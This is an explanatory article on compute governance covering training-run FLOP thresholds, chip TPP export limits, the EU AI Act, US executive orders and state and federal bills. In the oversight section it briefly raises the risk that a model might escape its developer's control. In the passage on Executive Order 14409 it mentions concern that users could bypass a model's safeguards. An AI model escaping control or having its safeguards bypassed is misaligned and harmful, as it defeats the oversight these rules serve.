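# Notification and size limits for large AI training runs and chip exports

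## What is being limited, and by whom

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power that developers need to build and run it. The European Union (EU) requires developers to report the largest AI models, and the United States requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to certain countries. Researchers have also proposed stricter limits on how much computing power a single project may use or a single machine may contain.

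In October 2022 the United States banned selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI. A year later President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required US companies to tell the government about very large AI projects, and the EU then adopted its AI Act. The United States has since revoked the order, as Ansari notes in *Beyond Training* (2026), but kept the chip controls.

### Training runs, chips and clusters

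Most current AI models are artificial neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A developer trains a network by passing huge amounts of data through it, much of it text and images from the internet, and adjusting the weights along the way. This computation is called a training run. Its size depends on the number of weights, the amount of data and how many times the developer reuses that data, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

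The unit of size is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers that may have a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs per second. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training run for OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, ten thousand times the figure for GPT-2, which OpenAI released four years earlier.

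Each use of a trained model requires further computation, called inference. A single chatbot answer takes a tiny fraction of the FLOP that training took, but the total across millions of users is large. Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that inference already used most of the world's AI computing power.

Both kinds of work run on AI chips, data-centre processors that perform great numbers of these operations in parallel. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. One chip is far too slow for a large training run, so developers network thousands into a cluster that works on one task. A data centre is the building that houses clusters and their power supply and cooling. Sastry and colleagues use the example of a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips that Amazon's cloud business had announced. An eight-chip server draws 10.2 kilowatts,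 so the whole cluster needs more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Most developers rent time on such a cluster from a cloud company, so the firm that conducts a training run is often not the one that holds the chips.

### Three objects and three tools

A rule about computing power can apply to a training run, a cluster or a shipped chip, and which of these it applies to determines who must comply. The developer is responsible for a training run, which may last months. A cluster stays in one place and can host many runs for many customers, so its owner is usually responsible. Chips are exported before anyone knows for certain what they will be used for, and the exporter is responsible for them.

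Governments and researchers have three tools to apply to these objects:

- **Notify.** The developer must tell an authority, and may then go ahead. Under *Article 52* in the European Commission's text of the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's meeting the Act's condition for the most capable models, or of learning that it will.
- **Cap.** Nobody may exceed a set size. Among the ideas that Sastry and colleagues examine are "compute caps", which would work through physical limits on how AI chips connect to one another, so that a buyer could not join them into a very large cluster.
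- **License.** The activity is forbidden until an authority approves it, case by case. US law treats the export of advanced AI chips to China in this way.

In principle, any tool, such as notification or licensing, can be applied to any object, such as training runs, clusters or chips. Executive Order 14110 applied notification to clusters as well as training runs, requiring companies to report where their large clusters were and how much computing power each contained. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips, which would extend notification to the chips themselves. Belfield suggests that the duty to give notice of a training run could grow over time into a licensing requirement, with regulators approving runs in advance as they already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

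Much of the law in this field comes from two authorities. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of items with both civil and military uses through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). As BIS's *Part 730* sets out, the EAR can require a licence because of what an item is, where it is going, who will receive it or what the recipient will do with it. Most exports under the EAR need no licence, but AI chips often do. The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. According to the Commission's *European AI Office* page, the Act lets the Commission test models, demand information from their developers and impose sanctions.

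### Why computing power

Timing makes it difficult to regulate an AI model's abilities directly. Belfield points out that developers and governments often learn what a model can do only after its training, sometimes only after its release, and by then a thief may have copied it. The computing power for a training run, however, is known beforehand. *Recital 112* in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the AI Act, which explains the EU's duty to notify, states that developers can tell in advance that a model will cross the threshold because training takes considerable planning and they allocate the computing power up front.

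Limits on the size of training runs work only if a run's size indicates something about the resulting model. The evidence that it does comes from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a network's error on its training task and the computation, data and number of weights used. As these grow, the error falls along a smooth curve. Developers have acted on this pattern. The computation behind notable models doubled about every six months from 2010 and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years, according to figures that Sastry and colleagues cite. Size is still only a rough proxy for danger. Sastry and colleagues caution that scaling laws predict average error far better than they predict a particular skill, which can appear abruptly.

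The same paper gives the standard argument that governments can also control computing power in practice. Its nineteen authors, who came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, compared computing power with the other inputs to a model, and with the finished model, on four properties. The ratings are their own judgements.

| | Computing power | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Trained model |
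|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider detect it? | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Can someone withhold it? | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Can a regulator count it? | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Do few suppliers provide it? | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

A large cluster can be detected because it needs an industrial building, a grid connection and construction permits. Access to chips can be withheld because a chip is a physical object that only one party can use at a time, and whoever holds it can disconnect everyone else. Data and algorithms can't be withheld in this way, because anyone who downloads a published method can copy it again with almost no effort. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Counting is the simplest of the four, because chips come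 in whole numbers and have published speeds, whereas nobody has a good measure of how much talent a laboratory employs.

The paper concedes that detection has clear limits. An owner could hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial site. Satellite images of a data centre reveal little about what its machines are doing, and most large data centres run ordinary business software. To find out whether a training run is under way, an inspector needs the operator's records, which raise questions of privacy and trade secrecy.

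Sastry and colleagues argue that regulating how people use finished models instead of how developers train them, as the law does with most products, would come too late for the gravest risks. Running a copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a government could not find every copy once the weights had leaked or the developer had published them. A pathogen designed with a model's help would also cause harm far from where the model ran.

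The most serious objection is Ansari's argument that a model's ability increasingly depends on computation after training. A developer can have a model reason at length, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. It can also connect the model to software tools, or compress a large model until it fits on consumer hardware. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in a model that uses more computation to answer. Those numbers are hypothetical, but the mechanism is real, and a rule based only on the size of the training run will miss some capable models. Ansari still regards training thresholds as a useful first screen.

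The objection applies more strongly to rules about training runs than to rules about chips. Running long reasoning for many users also takes thousands of AI chips, so a government that controls the chips still has some control over it. Neither kind of rule limits compressed models that run on home computers.

### The supply chain in outline

The fourth property in the table, the small number of suppliers, comes from how AI chips are made. The leading US designers are Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Fabrication prints a design onto silicon wafers, and the finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML makes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication capacity. The chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data.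 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) names three makers: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a step called advanced packaging, roughly eight weeks before the finished chip ships. Manufacturers build the chips into servers, and operators install the servers in data centres, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the rental market outside China. The main bottleneck in this chain changes over time. In 2025 the four designers used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory by value but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers, so Epoch AI concludes that memory and packaging limited production more than fabrication did.

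The AI chip supply chain depends on fewer firms than most other controlled technologies do. Belfield compares it with the goods on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of states that coordinates nuclear exports. Each of those goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three.

### Oversight and denial

These rules serve two aims. One is to oversee dangerous AI. A government wants to know who is building the most capable models, and to have someone test them, because such a model might help people make biological or cyber weapons or might escape its developer's control. The EU's duty to notify serves this aim. The other aim is to deny capability to rival states. BIS's *Part 730* describes export controls as a means of keeping goods from countries or persons that might put them to "uses inimical to U.S. interests".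 BIS (2026) said its November rule on remote access to chips was meant to stop people from getting around the existing restrictions by renting machines in third countries.

Oversight rules apply to training runs above a certain size, so they mainly affect a government's own leading companies. The European Commission expects its rules for the largest models to concern only a handful of firms. Rules meant to deny chips to other countries depend on where the chips are going. An exporter has to apply for a licence to send chips to a hospital in Shanghai, however harmless the research, while a company in California that trains a dangerous model on the same chips, bought at home, needs no export licence.

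A government can therefore restrict foreign access to chips without monitoring its own developers, and the United States has done so at the federal level. It revoked the order that required its developers to report large training runs and clusters, then extended the controls on foreign access to chips. Its commitment to denying access also has limits. Each refused licence means a lost sale, and although the guiding principles of BIS make US security its "paramount concern", they also warn against rules that hurt the competitiveness of American industry without an appreciable gain in security.

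Denying a state chips can also make it harder to oversee. A state that cannot buy chips has a strong reason to make its own, and if it succeeds, foreign governments can no longer deny it chips and lose their best way of estimating how many it has. Sastry and colleagues report this worry about China, which had produced a fairly advanced phone chip for Huawei despite the controls. They also report the counterargument that China was working towards independence long before October 2022. If so, the controls changed the pace of that effort more than its direction.

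Belfield tries to make the aims work together. Under his proposed Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only states that submitted their AI developers to international safeguards could import the most advanced chips. Supplying states would have to sell to any country that complied, including a rival, so a government that wanted to keep that rival behind would have to give up that aim to honour the agreement.

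## How the size of a training run or a chip is measured

Belfield's international safeguards, like existing reporting duties and export licences, depend on an agreed measure of computing power. Rules on training runs use total FLOP, while rules on chips use speed, which US export law measures with its own score, total processing performance (TPP). Either can be calculated from the other, given how long the chips run and how much of their speed goes into useful work.

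### Counting a training run

A developer can work out the size of a run from the model itself. This takes two numbers: the model's parameters, which for this purpose are its weights, and its training tokens, the words and fragments of words in the data. For each token the network multiplies every weight by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total, which makes 2 FLOP per weight. The training program then works back through the network to find how much each weight contributed to the error. That costs about twice as much, or 4 FLOP per weight. Hence:

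training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta reported training it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 4.05 × 10^11 and 1.56 × 10^13 gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, matching the figure in Epoch AI's database. This is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and well below California's 10^26.

For models that use only some of their weights for each token, the formula counts only the weights used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion per token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. With 37 billion weights, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place the model far above the EU threshold.

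The other method starts from the machines:

training FLOP ≈ chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into training. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta reported utilisation of 38 to 43% and about 30.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100. The H100's peak speed is 989.5 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so at 40% utilisation the total is 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 16% more than the first method gives. Some of those hours presumably went on interruptions and restarts.

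An inspector with access to a data centre could use the second method without knowing anything about the model. Outsiders usually lack the numbers for either method, since most leading developers no longer publish them. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates training compute from test scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute is known. When it tested this on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. An error of that size matters little for a model far from a threshold, but Epoch AI listed 22 models that it thought were below 10^25 FLOP but could not confidently rule out being above it.

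### Counting a chip

TPP starts from the multiply-accumulate, the step in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a total. The formula, as National Law Review (2026) sets it out, is twice the peak rate of these steps, in trillions per second, times the bit length of the operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. An H100 performs 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is:

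2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

The chip is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, but each number is twice as long, so the score is the same. The score includes bit length because a seller could otherwise double or halve a chip's quoted speed by testing it on numbers of a different length.

Export controls on a single chip begin at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, or 1,600 for some chips, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). An H100's TPP is more than three times 4,800. For a group of chips, the rules use aggregate TPP, the sum of the chips' individual TPPs.

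### The thresholds compared

Governments chose most of the thresholds in current use, but the lowest come from a proposed treaty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group, wants states to stop developing AI that far exceeds human ability. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the thresholds in its draft treaty.

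| Threshold | Where it comes from | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI's treaty: advance approval and monitoring of a training run | Proposal |
| 10^23 FLOP | MIRI's treaty: ban on larger amounts of further training for an existing model | Proposal |
| | European Commission guidelines: a sign that a model is general-purpose | Guidance |
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI's treaty: ban on larger training runs | Proposal |
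| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act: presumption that a model poses systemic risk | Law |
| | Draft US bill by the AI developer Anthropic | Private draft |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 | Law |
| | New York's RAISE Act | Law, effective 1 January 2027 |
| | Executive Order 14110: reporting of training runs | Revoked |
| 16 H100-equivalents | MIRI's treaty: monitoring of clusters | Proposal |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | Executive Order 14110: reporting of clusters | Revoked |
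| 4,800 TPP | US export controls: a single chip | Law |
| 12 million aggregate TPP | US remote access rule: computing power for companies from restricted countries | Law since 19 November 2026 |
| 26.9 million aggregate TPP | US AI Diffusion Rule: yearly allowance per customer without a licence | Never enforced, rescinded |

Limits on chips can be compared with limits on runs by dividing aggregate TPP by the bit length. Twelve million TPP is the combined TPP of 758 H100s, and at 16 bits it gives a peak of 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, close to what Meta achieved, the chips would deliver 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for training. The figures below assume this precision and utilisation, a network good enough for all the chips to work on one task, and no interruptions.

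| Size of cluster | H100s | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's monitored cluster | 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 12 million TPP | 758 | 39 days | 13 months | 10.6 years |
| 26.9 million TPP | 1,699 | 17 days | 6 months | 4.7 years |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | about 101,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

A company that rented 12 million TPP could therefore repeat a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, which MIRI estimates at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, in roughly five months. It could not train a model near the size of today's largest in any useful time. A March 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that final training runs make up only a minority of developers' spending on computing power for research and development, so developing a model on 758 chips would probably take much longer than the table suggests.

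Training time depends heavily on the assumptions. If the developer trains with 8-bit numbers instead, the H100s run twice as fast and 10^24 FLOP takes 19 days. MIRI says that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, which is two and a half times faster than the table. That figure is consistent with the chips running at their full 16-bit speed, or at about half their 8-bit speed. The executive order's cluster threshold counted operations per second without specifying a bit length, so a company could reach it with about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits or half that number at 8 bits.

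It takes fewer of the newer chips to exceed 12 million TPP. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips, 223 of its B300 chips or 574 of AMD's MI325X chips are enough. Nvidia also sells the B200 in racks of 72, and five racks exceed the threshold. The training times in the table stay the same for the B200, because its score rises in proportion to its 16-bit speed. Training takes longer on the B300, and a cluster of 223 would need about 58 days for 10^24 FLOP. The B300's score of 54,000 reflects its speed on 4-bit numbers, which suit running finished models, but by Nvidia's specifications it is no faster than the B200 at 16 bits.

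The new limit is small in electrical terms. The 758 H100s would fill 95 eight-chip servers and draw about one megawatt before cooling. BIS guidance of May 2025 had directed exporters' attention to data centres above ten megawatts.

### How well size tracks danger

Exceeding a compute threshold does not prove that a model is dangerous, and two 2024 papers disagreed about whether governments should rely on such thresholds. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued that the thresholds then in law were shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, and nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which scale. If governments used thresholds at all, she wanted them to change over time and to be combined with other measures of risk. In *Training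 Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accepted that compute was an imperfect proxy for risk but thought it the best available first filter, since developers can estimate it easily and in advance. They would use it to decide which models need a closer look, then choose safeguards based on tests of the model.

The two positions differ less than they seem to, and much depends on what happens to a model once it crosses the threshold. If the developer only has to notify an authority, catching a harmless model by mistake creates some extra paperwork, whereas a cap would forbid a useful model with no later review to correct the mistake.

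MIRI proposes a cap but acknowledges that a regulator can learn little from a FLOP count about how dangerous a model is. Scaling laws predict only a model's average error. Estimating danger requires knowing how that error relates to test performance, and how test performance relates to what the model can do in the world, which is notoriously hard. The laws also hold only while algorithms and data quality stay the same, and both are improving quickly. MIRI therefore doubts that anyone can say how many FLOP a dangerous model needs. Partly for this reason, its proposed treaty would also restrict research on algorithms.

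#### Better algorithms

In the best-known measurement of this improvement, Anson Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months, which is the source of the common figure of threefold a year. Their uncertainty range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to an improvement of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year. MIRI says more recent data point to a much faster trend than Ho and colleagues measured.

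If compute requirements halve every eight months, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 10^25 in about 27 months. At the ends of the range that Ho and colleagues gave, this would take 17 months or nearly four years. Developers could then reach an ability that a 10^26 threshold was meant to catch with a tenth of the compute. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) gives this as a reason to doubt that FLOP-based definitions will last. Anthropic raised a similar worry when it endorsed California's law, warning that the 10^26 threshold might leave some powerful models uncovered.

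#### Bigger models

As developers build larger clusters, a threshold that once covered only a few exceptional models also begins to cover ordinary ones. Epoch AI lists 33 publicly known models at or above 10^25 FLOP, but its newest entries date from mid-2025, so the true number must now be considerably higher. Only two of the 33 reach 10^26 FLOP. They are xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, for which Epoch AI calls its estimate speculative.

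Forecasts suggest that the number of models above a compute threshold could grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It extrapolates spending on the largest run, the price of computing and the number of models released each year. Varying these inputs gives about 10 models for 2027 in the cautious scenario and about 80 in the aggressive one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The European Commission expects its strictest rules to concern a handful of companies, which could still hold if the same few companies release most of these models.

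LawAI, a legal research institute, told California's policymakers that some models above a single threshold will turn out to need no special attention, while some models below it will need it. The institute argued that a law without a way to update its threshold will predictably fail.

#### Computation outside the main run

Both formulas were designed for a training run in which a model reads a fixed body of text. In reinforcement learning, the model instead attempts problems many times, and the training program strengthens whatever led to good answers. Each attempt takes about 2 FLOP per weight for every token the model writes, even if the developer discards the attempt. Chip-hours include this computation if the rules treat those hours as training, but a count of the tokens in the original text omits it. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said that it had run reinforcement learning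 at the same scale as the initial training, so the omission could halve the apparent size of such a training run. Epoch AI does not estimate the training compute of OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, because its method of inferring compute from test scores does not suit them.

Ansari's objection that computation at the time of use can replace training has also become more important in practice. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference, which means running models that carry out long tasks with software tools, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured by 8-bit arithmetic had grown only 2.6-fold. The gap affects the counting of chips as well as training runs, because TPP records only arithmetic speed and misses gains from faster memory and better software. A fixed amount of aggregate TPP therefore supports more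 work by AI agents than it did a year ago.

### Adding money to the test

The argument over ageing thresholds reached Congress in October 2026. Anthropic had given lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government block the release of the most dangerous models, as reported first by Politico and then in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, attacked the bill's scope in a post headed with the question of whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument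 on 30 November that small developers would find the costs harder to bear than large laboratories, and puts the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

This criticism of a FLOP threshold on its own is sound. MIRI puts the cost of a 10^24 FLOP run at around a million dollars, which implies roughly ten million for 10^25, and many start-ups can raise that much. But Anthropic says it based the bill on a framework that also has a financial test. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the rules would cover only developers that train models above 10^25 FLOP and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research and development budget above $1 billion. A start-up with one large model and modest revenue would be exempt. It is less certain whether the bill keeps this test, because the draft is private and the law firm Baker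 Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), takes the financial figures from the framework.

Other American proposals also use money as a threshold. California's law places its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, a figure legislators raised from $100 million in response to opposition (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in Congress, adds a revenue test to its definition of a frontier developer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

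A test based on revenue alone can miss laboratories that train very large models. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory with over $3 billion in funding, which could train a model above 10^26 FLOP without having any obligations under such a test. Anthropic's alternative condition, based on research spending, would cover such a laboratory once it spent enough.

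The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives, closes the gap another way. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the July version requires basic reports from any developer that trains a model above 10^26 operations, whatever its finances. Further duties begin at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The heaviest begin at $5 billion and $10 billion, which only about five companies reach. These figures may have changed, since the bill's sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, released an updated text in November (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*).

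Carnegie Endowment (2025) would regulate mainly the company rather than the model. Rules would apply once a developer's yearly spending on AI research or computing power passed a set amount, whatever the size of any single model. Regulators would not have to decide which computation belongs to which run, and a company couldn't escape the rules by splitting its work among several smaller models. But the rules would miss a small firm that reached a dangerous ability cheaply, which becomes more likely as algorithms improve.

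The remaining option is to measure the model directly. Anthropic (2026) says in the full text of its framework that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense as the FLOP needed for dangerous models fall. According to Zvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures in November 2026 on how the perplexity of its models had improved over time, and proposed perplexity as a measure for pacing AI development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so a lower value is better. It would register gains from algorithms and data that a FLOP count misses. However, it still has to be tied to real abilities, which MIRI considers very difficult, and a developer learns its value only once training is under way.

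## Duties to notify or report

Developers can estimate a run's compute in advance, so a law can require notice before training, but few do. Among the rules in the table that are now in force, only the EU's AI Act can give a government notice of a very large run before it starts. American states use a FLOP threshold to decide which developers their laws cover, then require those developers to publish documents and report accidents.

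| Rule | What triggers it | What the developer must do | Notice before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Model above 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission within two weeks | Yes, if the planned run exceeds the threshold |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Run above 10^26 FLOP, or cluster above 10^20 FLOP/s | Report plans, security measures and test results | Yes |
| Executive Order 14409 | Advanced cyber capabilities | Nothing compulsory; may give agencies early access | No |
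| California's SB 53 | Model above 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report at release; report serious incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Model above 10^26 FLOP | Register; publish safety documents; report incidents | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Model above 10^26 FLOP | Register; publish a report at release; report incidents | No |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | "Covered foundation models" | Give a US intelligence agency access before release | No |
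| China's generative AI rules | Service offered to the Chinese public | File with the regulator before launch | No |

### The EU's two-week notice

Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The total covers all computation that improves the model before release, including generating artificial training data and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower body of data). A model that stays below the threshold in its main training run can therefore cross it later.

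The two-week notice period can start before training, as soon as the developer learns that the model will meet this condition. In guidelines issued in July 2025, the Commission asked developers to estimate the compute before the main run begins. A developer that plans a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has to give notice months before there is a model to test. Developers may base the estimate on the model and its training data or on the chips used and their hours of operation, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. With that margin, a developer could honestly estimate 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that actually used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

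The notice must include information showing that the model meets the condition. The developer can also argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission may accept or reject that argument. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk based on other evidence, such as test results or the number of business users. The developer of any model in this class must test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

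Under the guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's model takes on the original developer's role only if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company adapting it would need to use more than about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to take on that role, an amount that by itself exceeds the EU threshold.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand a developer's technical records, which must include training compute and time, and it can test the model. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for withholding information or supplying false information. The Commission cannot forbid a training run, and a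 company could respond to an adverse decision by releasing the model outside Europe.

### The US reporting duty of 2023 to 2025

For nearly fifteen months, the United States had a wider reporting duty under President Biden's Executive Order 14110. The order based this duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information about industries important to national defence. Companies developing or intending to develop a model using more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about current and planned training. They also had to report who held the model's weights, how they protected them, and what testers had found when they tried to provoke dangerous behaviour. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Any company that acquired a computing cluster above the order's size limit had to report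 that too.

In September 2024 BIS proposed making these duties quarterly. Each quarter, a company would have reported any run or cluster above the thresholds that it had under way or planned for the next six months, then answered BIS's questions within 30 days. BIS would therefore have learned of most large runs before they began. Under the Defense Production Act, a wilful failure to comply can bring a fine of $10,000 or a year in prison. BIS thought that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and estimated the total burden at about 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each for 15 companies.

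BIS never issued a final rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and no federal duty to report training runs has replaced it.

### The voluntary federal scheme

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, has no FLOP threshold. Under the Federal Register text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the US National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the scheme covers, based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, and may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using this scheme to create a compulsory licence or approval for new models.

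The White House had considered a 90-day window but shortened it after industry objected, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). The Congressional Research Service says the scheme will leave gaps if a major developer declines to take part, if the agencies define covered models narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

Within two weeks of the order, the government used another means of pressure by directing Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. It was concerned that users could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so on 12 June it suspended access for everyone. Slaughter and May report that the government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, although limits on Mythos remained for organisations outside the United States.

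The Commerce Department had used its export-control powers and did not need the new scheme. On 26 June OpenAI announced that it had shown the government its plans for GPT-5.6 and, at the government's request, would first release the model to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress takes this as a sign that the action against Anthropic had changed what "voluntary" meant. OpenAI's statement shows that it changed the launch at the government's request, but the Center is inferring why OpenAI agreed. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) calls the action against Anthropic a de facto licensing regime and argues that it makes federal legislation urgent.

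Developers still have no general federal duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour they discover in testing, as CNA explained in September. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and state laws cover leaks of personal data. If a model behaves alarmingly in a test but nobody loses money or data, the company may have no clear duty to disclose the result.

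### The state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer can't avoid the law by training in integer arithmetic.

The developer must publish a report when it releases such a model. It must notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework and, normally every three months, send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

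A developer can start and finish a run above the threshold without informing California. The report at release includes details such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions, but need not include training compute, even though the model falls under the law because of its compute. The quarterly summaries come closest to early warning, since they can cover a model that the developer uses but has not released.

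New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents. Large developers must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has since adopted SB 315, which follows a model that *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) traces to California.

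SB 53 responds to a problem that Ziosi describes, which is that lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act early but leave the public exposed if they wait. The law therefore leaves companies to design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and lets the state check it. California has yet to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents, partly because the law counts the theft of a model's weights as an incident only if it leads to death or injury.

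### Bills before Congress

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bring much of California's system into federal law. Its definition of an incident is broader than California's, because a theft of weights would count even if nobody had yet been harmed. The developer would have 72 hours to report it to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The July text also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10^26 threshold.

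One clause would forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a model above the threshold without first filing a disclosure statement, with a penalty of $10,000 a day. The statement would identify only the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts, and would not cover planned runs. Nor would the clause guarantee notice before training, because a company could first qualify as a large developer only after it had started to train such a model, and would then have up to 90 days to file. A cluster at the revoked order's reporting threshold could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about a third of that time.

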